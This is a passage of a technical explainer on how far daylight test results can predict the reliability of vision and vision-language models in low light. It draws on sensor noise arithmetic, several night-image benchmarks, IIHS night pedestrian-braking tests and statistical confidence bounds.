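# Inferring a vision model's reliability in untested conditions such as low light

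## The inference from tested to untested conditions

A vision model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as which animal it shows or where the pedestrians are. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text, so a user can ask whether anyone is standing on the stairs. Developers mostly test both kinds on well-lit images, but many of these models run around the clock in cars, robots and security cameras, where a large share of the images are taken in the dark.

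*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for household-robot VLMs because they use ideal images, although these robots have to cope with unlit rooms and power cuts. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of general VLM benchmarks, whose subjects are mostly well lit, prominent and sharp. If nobody has tested a model in the dark, people have to infer its reliability there from other evidence.

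### What a test score covers

To score a model, testers collect images, have people label each one with the right answer, run the model and count how many of its answers differ from the labels. A model that gets 40 of 2,000 images wrong has a failure rate of 2% on that test set. Published benchmarks often use more elaborate measures that also compare the model's output with the labels. Object detectors, for instance, usually get a mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the detector finds more of the objects and falls when it reports objects that are not there.

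The error count describes only the 2,000 test pictures. It can be used to estimate the failure rate on new pictures only if they come from the same source and are collected in the same way. The test set is then a random sample, like the respondents in a poll, and its margin of error can be calculated. With 40 errors in 2,000 pictures, the true rate probably lies between about 1.4% and 2.7%. More test images would narrow that range, but they wouldn't improve the estimate for pictures from a different source, just as polling more people in one town doesn't measure opinion in the next.

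A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. Some shifts change only the proportions of different kinds of images. If a tenth of the test images and half of the images in use were taken at night, the tester can score the night images separately and give them more weight. Other shifts introduce images outside the support of the test distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If a test was shot entirely at noon, a midnight photograph is outside its support, and the tester has no night images to reweight.

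### Conditions and light levels

Here, a condition is a state of the surroundings that affects the image, such as daylight, street lighting or darkness. In a favourable condition, the camera produces a clear image and the model has had ample training data from that condition. The two usually go together, since people take most of their photographs in good light.

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. Everyday values vary greatly. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (Loh and Chan, 2018) cites outdoor measurements of 0.2 to 5 lux, under a mixture of street lamps and moonlight, from an earlier collection of very dark photographs.

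| Situation | Illuminance (lux) |
|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 32,000–100,000 |
| Overcast day | 1,000 |
| Office | 320–500 |
| Family living room | 50 |
| Public area with dark surroundings | 20–50 |
| Street lamps and moonlight | 0.2–5 |
| Full moon, clear sky | 0.05–0.3 |
| Starlight, overcast | 0.0001 |

A pavement under street lamps thus gets at least 6,000 times less light than the same pavement in direct sun. Light levels also vary widely at night. A brightly lit square and a dim side street can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a model's decent record in the square does not establish that it will be reliable in the side street.

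### Two steps that people run together

The condition-level failure rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong within one condition. The operating profile is the share of use that falls in each condition. Weighting the first by the second gives the overall failure rate. With w for a condition's share of use and r for the failure rate within it:

overall failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

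Going from a daylight test to a statement like "this model is 98% reliable" therefore takes two separate inferences:

- From the failure rate in good light to the failure rate in the dark. This depends on the model, the camera and what darkness does to the picture.
- From the condition-level rates to the overall rate. This is plain arithmetic, but it needs the operating profile, and no image test can supply that. It comes from knowing how people use the device.

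The failure rates for each condition can be right while the assumed mix of conditions is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a model fails on 2% of cases by day and on a measured 20% by night. Its overall failure rate is 3.8% at a site where a tenth of the cases occur after dark, but 11% at a site where half of them do, even though the model and its day and night rates are the same. The weights should be shares of cases rather than hours, because a site can be dark half the time and have very few cases then.

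A score on a mixed test set is already an average across conditions, weighted by the test set's own mix rather than the operating profile. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* how this can mislead a buyer. They call a condition "uncovered" when the test set has too little of it, and they deliberately built such a test set with 1,000 daytime and 100 night-time images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They then compared two detectors, one trained only on day images and one trained on both day and night. The day-only detector scored higher on this test set, with a mean average precision of 0.467 against 0.462. When they added more real night images, without changing either detector, the order reversed, to 0.427 against 0.443, because night now had more weight in the average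 and the day-only detector is the worse of the two at night. A lead of 0.005 could easily be noise, but the same reversal occurred in their second experiment, on pictures from wildlife cameras.

### A noon test and a car park

A hypothetical firm sells a camera that uses a vision model to detect people. The firm tested the model at noon on 2,000 frames with one person in each, and the model missed 40 people. A customer mounts the camera on a post in a car park that is open day and night.

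The customer can rely on the noon test for a few things:

- The miss rate at noon is about 2%, as long as the car park resembles the test site in distances, viewing angle and crowding.
- Some misses have nothing to do with light, such as a person half hidden behind a van. There is little reason to expect those to go away after sunset.

The test leaves the customer in the dark about rather more:

- The miss rate at midnight. A noon rate of 2% is compatible with 3% at midnight and with 60%.
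- Failures that only darkness or artificial light can set off, for instance when headlights shine into the lens or a dark coat blends into a shadow.
- The light level at which the trouble starts, and so whether dusk is already a problem.
- Whether a rival model that missed 60 people at noon would do better at night.
- False alarms at any hour, since every test frame had a person in it.

The overall miss rate is also unknown. To estimate it, the customer needs both a midnight miss rate and a count of visitors by hour.

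The noon result has some bearing on performance at night. A model that missed half the people at noon would probably do badly at midnight too, and most buyers would sensibly rule it out. But this is an expectation about how cameras and models usually behave, which the noon frames cannot confirm. The expectation is less reliable if the camera switches to infrared after dark, as the wildlife cameras in the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues mostly do, because the model then receives a different kind of image.

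The firm could also avoid the inference by declaring the camera fit for daylight only. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker or operator declares it fit to operate.

### Why dark test images are scarce

The best way to find out how reliable a vision model is in low light is to take pictures at night, label them and test the model on them. The main obstacle is a shortage of labelled dark images.

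Standard image datasets contain very few low-light images. Loh and Chan counted them in three of the most widely used datasets and found 565 in Microsoft COCO (0.23%), 450 in ImageNet (0.03%) and 353 in PASCAL VOC (1.34%). The counts are approximate, date from 2018, and use a broad definition of low light that includes twilight scenes and objects in deep shadow. In ImageNet's 2012 validation set, which researchers commonly use to compare classifiers, they found 38 such images (0.08%), so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

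*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that night images make up 40% of the BDD100K driving images labelled with boxes for object detection, but only 3%, or 345 images, of those in which every pixel is assigned a class, which takes more work. Several other well-known driving datasets consist mainly of clear daytime scenes. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) describes existing night datasets as only somewhat dim, with little of the image noise that comes with extreme low light.

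Labelling is a large part of the work. A professional team needed 3.3 hours per image to label the fog, night, rain and snow scenes of Sakaridis and colleagues. For *MUSES* (2024), a dataset for driving under uncertainty, annotators spent 11,827 hours on 2,500 images. The average time per image ranged from three hours for easy scenes to eight hours and forty minutes for the hardest.

In an earlier paper, *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, the same Zurich group (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) inspected those 345 night images of BDD100K and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them. Annotators had often marked dark sky as building, for example. For its own test set, the group showed annotators a daytime photograph of the same spot. Even with this help, they labelled only 151 night images, and about a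 fifth of the labelled pixels lay in regions that they could not identify with certainty from the night image alone.

Such regions raise an awkward question about what counts as a failure. If a person is in the picture and no human can see them, is a model wrong to miss them? Researchers have settled this differently:

- The makers of the NightCity dataset, in *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), leave out the regions that humans found too hard to label.
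- The Zurich group keeps unreadable regions wherever the daytime photograph reveals their content, and accepts either the true label or an answer of "invalid".
- Yee and colleagues base the label on whether a human could make the person out, so a model that reports nobody in a pitch-black frame has made no mistake.

All three rules are defensible for comparing models. But the car park's owner wants to know how often someone walks past undetected, and a night score under any of these rules could understate that rate.

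Some teams now use models to reduce the work of labelling. For *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset on the quality of night photographs, four large models drafted labels, the team kept those on which at least three agreed, and people then checked and corrected them. This probably saves a lot of time, but the annotators start from the output of models whose accuracy in low light is in doubt.

Matched pairs are even harder to get. Each pair shows the same scene by day and by night, so a tester can attribute a difference in score to the light rather than to different streets or traffic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected such pairs for *DarkDriving* on a closed 69-acre test field. They recorded a route at about 9 miles per hour, had a self-driving car repeat it by day and by night past parked vehicles, and matched frames whose camera positions differed by no more than 5 centimetres. Eight days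 of recording gave over 60,000 images and 13,811 candidate pairs. Four people then spent five hours each removing pairs with stray vehicles or poor alignment, which left 9,538. The team labelled only cars because the field had so little traffic, so the labels can't be used to test pedestrian detection.

### What people use instead of a test in the dark

When researchers don't have enough labelled night images to measure a model's failure rate in the dark, they try to estimate it from four other sources of evidence. Each requires an assumption in place of the missing measurement. The operating profile must still come from another source.

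- Darkened images. Synthetic darkening means altering a well-lit image by computation so that it resembles one taken in low light. The label carries over from the original at no cost. Park and colleagues do this on an approximate reconstruction of the RAW image, the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into a viewable picture, since that is where the noise arises. Yee and colleagues go further and render whole scenes by computer. Their simulated fixed camera looks at a single person from 5 to 23 metres away at morning, noon, evening and midnight, which is close to the car park case except that no real camera took the pictures.
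- A curve over light levels. A tester measures the model at several levels of illuminance, fits a curve and extends it to levels darker than any in the test. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape.
- The record of other models. If other people have tested many models both by day and by night, the relation between the two sets of scores gives a prediction for a new model from its daylight score alone. The new model has to behave like the old ones.
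- Unlabelled night images. An operator can leave a camera running overnight and collect thousands of dark frames for almost nothing. Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs on such frames, for instance from how confident it is, and they work only if those outputs still track its errors in the dark.

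## What low light does to images and to accuracy

Whether any of these four substitutes works depends on how low light affects images and a model's accuracy. Much of the damage occurs inside the camera, before the model receives the image, and simple arithmetic can describe it.

### From photons to pixel values

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. Light arrives as separate photons, and a cell turns some of them into electrons, called photoelectrons, which collect until the exposure ends. The camera then measures the charge in each cell and stores it as a number. When a cell has collected few photoelectrons, that number becomes unreliable for several reasons:

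- Photon shot noise. Photons arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving stone, so two identical exposures rarely give the same count. If a cell collects S photoelectrons on average, a single count typically lies about √S away from that average.
- Read noise. The electronics that measure the charge add a random error of their own. Its typical size, r, is a few electrons in many modern sensors and does not depend on the light.
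- Quantization. The camera rounds each measurement to the nearest of a limited number of steps.
- Clipping to black. The camera subtracts a fixed offset so that an unlit cell reads zero on average, and it sets any result below zero to zero.

Shot noise and read noise are independent of each other, so their variances, S and r², add up:

signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + r²)

With a read noise of r = 3 electrons, this gives:

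| Photoelectrons (S) | Noise, √(S + 9) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

In the upper rows, shot noise dominates and the ratio is close to √S, so losing 99% of the light reduces the ratio by a factor of about ten. Once S falls below r², which is 9 here, read noise dominates and the ratio falls almost in proportion to the light.

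To find a person, a model needs a difference between the person and the background. Suppose a pixel on a dark coat collects 10 photoelectrons and a pixel on the wall behind it collects 12. The difference is 2, but the combined noise from both pixels is about 6.3. With a thousand times more light, the difference is 2,000 and the noise is about 148. The coat is therefore lost in the noise in low light but clearly visible in bright light, even though it reflects the same share of the light in both cases.

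A person covers many pixels, and averaging over N pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √N. A large figure can therefore remain detectable even when no single pixel is informative. A distant figure has fewer pixels to average. In the simulated camera of Yee and colleagues, a metre of the scene spans 187.5 pixels at 5.4 metres and 43.8 pixels at 23 metres, so a person covers about 18 times fewer pixels at the farther distance. Someone who is both far away and badly lit is therefore much harder to detect than one would expect from either problem alone.

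Rounding and clipping then remove some of the detail that survives the noise. If a cell can hold 10,000 photoelectrons and the camera divides that range into 4,096 steps, each step is worth about 2.4 photoelectrons, and the coat and the wall end up one step apart. Clipping is worse because it can't be undone, so brightening the image won't separate the coat from the wall if both come out as zero.

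The camera then turns these readings into a viewable picture by amplifying them, filling in colours, suppressing noise, sharpening edges and usually compressing the file. Amplification brightens the picture but multiplies the noise as well as the signal. Noise suppression smooths the picture and can also wipe out faint texture.

Loh and Chan ran a standard denoising program on the 7,363 photographs in their Exclusively Dark (ExDark) dataset, then repeated a test of four older methods that draw boxes around likely objects. A method based on edges found 54.9% of the objects, up from 53.0% before denoising. One based on patches of similar pixels fell from 34.3% to 31.1%, apparently because the program left blocky marks on the objects. Loh and Chan conclude that noise is only part of the problem and that dark images also lack signal, which a denoiser cannot restore.

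### Longer exposure and motion blur

A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio because S grows in proportion to exposure time. Quadrupling the exposure raises S from 10 to 40 and the ratio from 2.3 to 5.7. But anything that moves also travels four times as far during the exposure, and the camera records it as a streak.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second across the view of the simulated camera, 5.4 metres away, moves about a quarter of a pixel during an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the smear is about nine pixels long. The smear is often worse when the camera itself moves. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 46 centimetres in 1/30 of a second, so nearby parked vehicles and signs smear as well.

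Wang and colleagues faced this trade-off when they recorded the matched pairs in DarkDriving. They lowered the camera's rate from 10 frames per second by day to 6 at night to leave more time for each exposure, and drove at only 9 miles per hour, partly to prevent blur. This was sensible for matching frames, but the dataset probably has less blur than a car's camera would record at ordinary speeds.

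A camera can gather more light without extra blur if it has larger sensor cells or a wider lens opening. Both have limits, and a fixed camera's lens is usually fully open well before midnight. After that, any further loss of light means more noise, more blur or both. Two cameras on the same post can balance noise and blur differently, so their images can degrade in different ways on the same night.

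### Headlights, glare and lost colour

Night scenes are rarely evenly dark. A headlight can fill a sensor cell to capacity, and the pixel then turns white regardless of what was there. If the camera shortens its exposure to avoid this, the pixels showing a pedestrian beside the headlight collect even fewer photoelectrons.

Some light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over the dark parts of the picture as glare, which adds noise but no information. If glare adds 100 photoelectrons to each of the coat and the wall, the difference between them is still 2, but the noise in that difference rises from 6.3 to 15.5. A person can therefore be harder to detect in a picture that is brighter overall.

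Loh and Chan found something similar when they sorted their photographs into ten kinds of lighting. The older methods found the smallest share of objects in the darkest pictures and, to the researchers' surprise, in those with several bright lamps. They attribute the latter result to clutter and irregular lighting in those scenes. So a lux reading is useful for describing a scene, but it does not determine how hard the scene is for a model.

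Low light also degrades colour. Each sensor cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and receives only part of the light, so the camera has to compute colours from several noisy readings. Artificial lamps can also lack whole parts of the spectrum. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a walk through a home under strong red light, in which two doors became nearly invisible. A model correctly counted five doors in the daytime video but only three in the night one. The paper also reports that models which estimate distances from images produced false halos around lamps and lost the shape of dark areas entirely.

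### Failures that daylight can and cannot trigger

Some causes of failure are present at any hour, so a test in good light can expose them:

- Occlusion, as when a van hides half of a person.
- Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs.
- Objects that are very small in the picture, or cut off by its edge.

Others need darkness or artificial light:

- An object buried in noise, or clipped to the same black as its background.
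- Blur from an exposure that the camera lengthened because of the dark.
- Headlights that hide a person behind glare, or lamps that draw a model's response away from the object.

Loh and Chan saw this division when they inspected individual errors. On well-lit photographs from Microsoft COCO, the older methods missed objects mostly because the objects were tiny. On the dark photographs, they failed because of noise or objects blending into their surroundings. Loh and Chan also mapped which parts of an image most strongly activated a neural network, a model that learns its own features from examples. When the network misclassified a bright photograph, it usually responded most strongly to some other object. In the dark photographs, it often responded most strongly to a lamp.

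The two groups overlap somewhat. A noon photograph can contain a deep shadow, and a fast enough object blurs at any hour. Darkness can also make an ordinary daytime failure more common. In one video recorded by Zhang and colleagues, a model read the price of a bottle of milk by day but not at night, when the small tag was too dim. A daylight test with smaller tags might have hinted at that weakness, but no number of daylight frames would have shown how the red lamps affected the doors.

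### ExDark and the effect of training data

Models are less accurate in low light partly because the images are missing signal and partly because most models were trained on too few low-light images. The 2018 ExDark study was an early attempt to measure the effect of that shortage.

Loh and Chan took ResNet-50, an image-classifying neural network that was among the best of its day, and further trained versions of it to recognize 12 kinds of object. Each version received 4,800 photographs, and the versions differed only in their mix of bright photographs from COCO and dark ones from ExDark.

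| Training mix (bright : dark) | Accuracy on bright images | Accuracy on dark images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| 9 : 1 | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| 5 : 5 | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| 0 : 10 | 46.3% | 62.6% |

Replacing a tenth of the bright photographs with dark ones raised accuracy on dark images by almost six percentage points without lowering accuracy on bright ones. Someone who tested the two versions only on bright images would have had no reason to prefer the second. When the researchers trained on all the relevant COCO images instead of the small bright selection, accuracy on bright images fell slightly to 61.6%, but accuracy on dark images rose to 50.8%. Choosing between these two models by their accuracy on bright images would therefore have selected the one that performed worse in the dark.

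They then examined the features inside the network trained on equal parts bright and dark photographs, which are the numbers it uses to classify objects. The researchers had expected brightness to have little effect on these features. On a two-dimensional map of the features, however, bright and dark photographs formed visibly separate groups, even within the region for cats and dogs. They concluded that the network had learned partly different features for the same object in different light.

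The two groups of images also came from different sources, which weakens that conclusion. COCO images are full of small and half-hidden objects, while ExDark images mostly show the whole object, and many came from photo-sharing sites and films. The network may have learned to tell the collections apart as much as the lighting. The edge-based method even found a larger share of the objects in the dark set than in the bright one (53% against 44%), and it is very unlikely that darkness helped. The accuracy figures have the same problem, so the gap of almost 20 points in the first row combines the effect of light with those of the other differences between the collections.

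Much larger models have since replaced ResNet-50, and its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Comparing unmatched collections is still as hard as it was in 2018.

### The same scenes by day and by night

Matched data avoid most of that difficulty. Three recent datasets provide them, but only some use pictures taken with a camera, and not all include enough information to compare models.

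#### EgoNight

EgoNight consists of first-person video, like that from a camera in smart glasses. Zhang and colleagues rendered 50 pairs of indoor videos, each showing a scene once in daylight and once at night, with the same camera path. They also recorded 20 real pairs in Sofia. For each of these, the wearer filmed a walk by day, then repeated it in the dark while following the first video on a phone. Another 20 real night videos from Oxford have no matching daytime version.

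The benchmark has 3,658 questions, such as what stands on a shelf or how to get back to the kitchen. For eight of the twelve question types, the same question and answer apply by day and at night. Averaged over ten VLMs, accuracy on these questions declined by 32.8% on the rendered pairs and by 25.0% on the recorded ones. The best models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, answered only about 31% of the night questions correctly. Accuracy fell most on questions about recognizing objects and reading text. It fell less on navigation and counting, which were already hard by day.

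Some of the decline comes from the scoring rules. The prompt required models to always give an answer, and an answer that the video was too dark counted as wrong unless the reference answer was the same. The model that answered that it could not read the price of the milk got no credit, though that reply would be much better for a blind shopper than an invented price. A high failure rate therefore does not necessarily mean that models often gave confident wrong answers.

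GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it had also drafted the questions and answers and marked the results, so the researchers checked for bias in two ways. GPT-4.1 scored 26.7% on questions whose drafted answers people had left unchanged and 27.9% on those that people had written or altered, so its own wording did not give it an advantage. On a sample of 300 answers, human checkers agreed with 95.7% of its marks.

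Zhang and colleagues partly separated the effects of darkness, noise and motion blur in their rendered night videos. Average accuracy was 18.5% in moderately dark scenes, 15.9% in darker scenes with visible noise and 13.0% when they added motion blur as well. They describe the added darkness and noise as more damaging than the blur, although the blur lowered average accuracy slightly more. The noise was grain that the rendering program leaves when it traces fewer rays of light, so it only approximates sensor noise.

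GPT-4.1 did best on the unpaired Oxford videos, scoring 39% against 31% on the Sofia videos, even though the Oxford lighting was the most difficult of the three sets. The researchers think this is because annotators had no daytime version and could ask only about what they could make out in the dark. If that is right, a night test that people label from night images alone will tend to make a model look better than it is.

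The ranking of models changed from day to night in one of the two smaller tasks for which Zhang and colleagues report individual scores. In the first task, four models had to pick out which of ten daytime clips showed the same place as a given clip. All four did worse when the given clip showed the place at night, but their order stayed the same on both the rendered and the recorded pairs. In the second, four models estimated distances in the rendered videos. The model called DAC ranked second by day, with 25.5% of pixels within 25% of the true distance, and last at night, with 21.6%. For the questions, the daytime and nighttime rankings can't be compared because daytime accuracy is reported only as an average over all models.

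Training on night videos helped, which supports the idea that unfamiliarity causes part of the accuracy loss. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70% of the videos, its accuracy on the remaining real ones rose from 16.4% to 25.6%. Training only the part that processes images raised its object recognition from 8% to 35%. But training only the part that processes language raised it about as much, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how the benchmark words its answers.

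#### SynDORBench

All images in SynDORBench are rendered. Yee and colleagues asked 17 VLMs whether a person was visible in each frame, and ran YOLO11x, a conventional object detector, on the same frames. The figures below are averages over the three distances. The macro-F1 score gives "person" and "no person" equal weight.

| Model | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Night macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
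| gemma-3-4b | 100.0% | 86.3% | 52.4% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5% | 78.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| Perception-LM-3B | 88.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 80.4% | 60.5% | 54.3% |
| YOLO11x | 78.0% | 54.7% | 49.0% |

The loss at close range is especially informative for the car park case. At 5.4 metres, nine of the 18 models scored above 99% by day, so a buyer could not have told them apart by those scores. At night, the same nine scored from 61% to 93%.

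The models nevertheless rank in nearly the same order by day and at night. By average accuracy, the best two and the worst three are the same, and the rank correlation across all 18 models is 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. The larger changes are in the middle of the ranking, where Perception-LM-3B drops from tenth to fourteenth and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B rises from fourteenth to tenth.

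Every frame in the benchmark contains one person, so by day the right answer is always yes, and a model that answered yes to everything would score 100%. At night the right answer is yes only if a human could make the person out. The model with the highest night accuracy, gemma-3-4b, ranks eleventh in macro-F1, which suggests that it answers yes nearly every time, including when no person is visible. The daytime scores can't reveal this bias, which would cause constant false alarms in a security camera.

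The night labels are also uncertain. People judged only 2,000 frames, and a statistical classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. The classifier was 90.5% accurate in validation, so perhaps one night label in ten is wrong. Errors at that rate matter little for a drop of 35 points, but they could easily account for a difference of two or three points between models.

Yee and colleagues also ran the night frames through a simulation of a night-vision camera's processing, which amplifies the image, suppresses noise and increases contrast. Accuracy rose for 17 of the 18 models, in one case from 40% to 69%, but fell from 79% to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A night score therefore applies to a particular combination of camera and model, and may not hold if an operator changes the camera, or perhaps just its software.

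#### DarkDriving

The DarkDriving images are recorded, and the dataset has by far the most real pairs of the three. Its night scenes cover 12 lighting arrangements, from no street lamps to lamps on both sides combined with other vehicles' high beams. However, Wang and colleagues built it mainly to test programs that brighten night images, and they report car detection only on the night half. Readers therefore cannot use their results to calculate the drop from day to night or a change in ranking.

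A YOLOv11 detector trained on COCO reached an average precision of 0.316 on DarkDriving's night images. After further training on DarkDriving's daytime images, its night score fell to 0.166, even though those images show the same track and the same kind of parked cars. The extra daytime training seems to have made the detector more dependent on daylight.

Brightening the images first did not reliably help either. Five of six brightening programs lowered the original detector's score. One of them, LLFormer, produced images much closer to the real daytime photographs by a standard measure of similarity, yet the detection score fell to 0.161. The sixth program, SNR-Aware, raised the original detector's score to 0.363 and the retrained detector's to 0.550. SNR-Aware was trained on DarkDriving pairs, and because the researchers split each drive at random between training and testing, its training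 data included scenes very similar to those in the test. The gain would probably be smaller on roads outside its training data.

### Night tests of pedestrian braking

Tests on pictures and videos don't cover the rest of the machine, such as its radar and brakes. Automatic emergency braking, which often uses radar as well as a camera, detects an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has tested how well such systems avoid pedestrians in light and darkness. It published its first night results in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

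Design News' *IIHS Flunks Half the Class in Nighttime Collision Avoidance* describes how testers drove at an adult dummy in surroundings lit at less than 1 lux, about as brightly as by a full moon. In one scenario the dummy crossed the road, and the car approached at 12 or 25 miles per hour. In the other it moved along the edge of the lane, and the car approached at 25 or 37. The testers made five runs of each test on dry pavement, with separate trials for low and high beams, and scored the average reduction in speed. The 1 lux figure excludes the headlights, which add much more light, at least where they point.

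Four of the 23 cars and small pickups earned the top night rating, "superior", and seven earned the next, "advanced". The other 12 got "basic" or no credit. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every run, according to Fortune's *automatic braking not effective at spotting nighttime pedestrians* (2022).

The same models had done much better in the light. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Reports Pedestrian Detection Tech Rarely Works After Dark* puts the number that performed well by day at 19 of 23, and eight of the 12 with poor night results had earned one of the top two ratings by day, as Fortune reports. If "performed well" means one of those two ratings, the rest follows by subtraction:

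| Daytime rating | Superior or advanced at night | Basic or no credit at night |
|---|---|---|
| Superior or advanced | 11 | 8 |
| Lower | 0 | 4 |

No vehicle that did poorly by day did well at night, so the daytime rating was useful for ruling vehicles out. It was much less useful for choosing among the 19 that passed, since eight of them did not perform as well in the dark. The night test therefore changed the order of the vehicles, at least by separating some that the daytime ratings had placed together near the top.

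The day and night ratings aren't perfectly comparable, because the daytime programme also includes a child who steps out from between parked cars. The institute left that test out at night because few child pedestrians die then. A poor rating also doesn't prove that the vision model failed, since the radar, the brakes or the software that combines the sensor data may be responsible.

Moonlight with headlights is also only one nighttime condition. Kidd and Spivey (2025) examined the effects of road lighting and pedestrian clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*.

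Crash records show the same pattern outside the test track. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) summarizes a study of police-reported crashes. The study found that pedestrian braking systems reduced crashes in daylight and on well-lit roads but had virtually no effect at night on unlit roads, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes occur.

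## What a test in good light says about overall reliability

The pedestrian braking tests exposed a gap between day and night because the institute measured both. A buyer who has only a daylight result has to work out how far it limits the overall failure rate. With just two conditions, the weighted sum is:

overall failure rate = w_day × r_day + w_night × r_night

A daylight test estimates r_day. Without night trials or further assumptions, r_night can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between w_day × r_day and w_day × r_day + w_night. These limits differ by w_night, the share of use that falls at night. More daylight trials make the estimate of r_day more precise but don't bring the limits closer together.

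Suppose a quarter of the visitors to the car park arrive after dark. The camera missed 2% of people at noon, so its overall miss rate is 1.5% if it detects everyone at night and 26.5% if it detects nobody.

### What a daylight test can settle

The lower limit holds however the camera performs at night. A customer who can accept an overall miss rate of at most 1% can reject this camera on the noon test alone. This is so even if the true noon rate is 1.4%, the low end of the plausible range given sampling error, because daytime misses would still amount to 1.05% of all cases. Daylight images are cheap to collect, so it makes sense to test on them first and drop the models that fail.

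Daylight tests also find faults that occur at any hour, and fixing those will probably reduce the number of misses at night too.

Further testing brings diminishing returns, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a command and control program. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. They explain that frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Daylight testing of a vision model probably has similarly diminishing returns, and it never reveals the faults that only darkness can trigger.

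### No failures in 3,000 trials

Now take a much better model, which passed 3,000 independent daylight trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is q, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − q, and N trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05

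N × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives:

q ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group, if N is the number of patients in that subgroup. If a trial had no patients over 80, the rule gives no limit on the rate of side effects for people over 80, however many younger patients took the drug. Likewise, a test done only in daylight gives no limit on the model's error rate at night.

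With a quarter of use at night, the overall failure rate of this model can therefore be as low as 0 or as high as:

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 100% ≈ 25.1%

Another three million clean daylight trials would lower the upper limit to 25.0%.

### Adding a few night trials

Suppose the tester adds 300 night trials and the model passes them all. The rule of three now gives an upper bound of 1% for the night rate, and the limit for the overall rate becomes:

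0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% ≈ 0.33%

This figure relies on two bounds, each with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, so the joint confidence is at least 90%.

A better calculation gives a lower limit at higher confidence. If the day rate and the night rate were both at their upper bounds, the clean record would have a chance of only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, therefore consider only the combinations of rates under which the whole clean record has at least a 5% chance. For small rates, that condition is roughly:

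3,000 × r_day + 300 × r_night ≤ 3.0

Raising the overall rate by one percentage point would add 40 to the total capped at 3.0 if the extra failures happened by day, but only 12 if they happened at night. The overall rate is therefore highest when r_day is zero and r_night is 1%, which uses the full 3.0. This gives an overall limit of 0.25%, with 95% confidence. For any number of conditions, the limit is about 3.0 times the largest ratio of a condition's share of use to its number of trials.

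Applied to 3,000 clean daylight trials and various numbers of clean night trials, the method gives these 95% limits:

| Clean night trials | Upper limit, night rate | Upper limit, overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.74% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.07% |

Ten night trials therefore lower the limit far more than three million extra daylight trials would. More night trials stop helping at about 1,000, when the mix of trials matches the mix of use and the daylight trials become the limiting factor.

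Failures at night would be informative too. If the model failed three of the first ten night trials, its night failure rate would probably lie between 7% and 65%. Even the low end of that range would add 1.7 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is enough to reject the model for many uses.

### Why 1,000 frames from one dark street are few trials

These limits depend on assumptions that can easily fail for a camera. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They include that the tests follow the same distribution as real use and that each test is independent of the others. Bishop and Povyakalo note that a nuclear reactor's protection system can meet the independence requirement because it normally resets after every shutdown and always starts from the same state.

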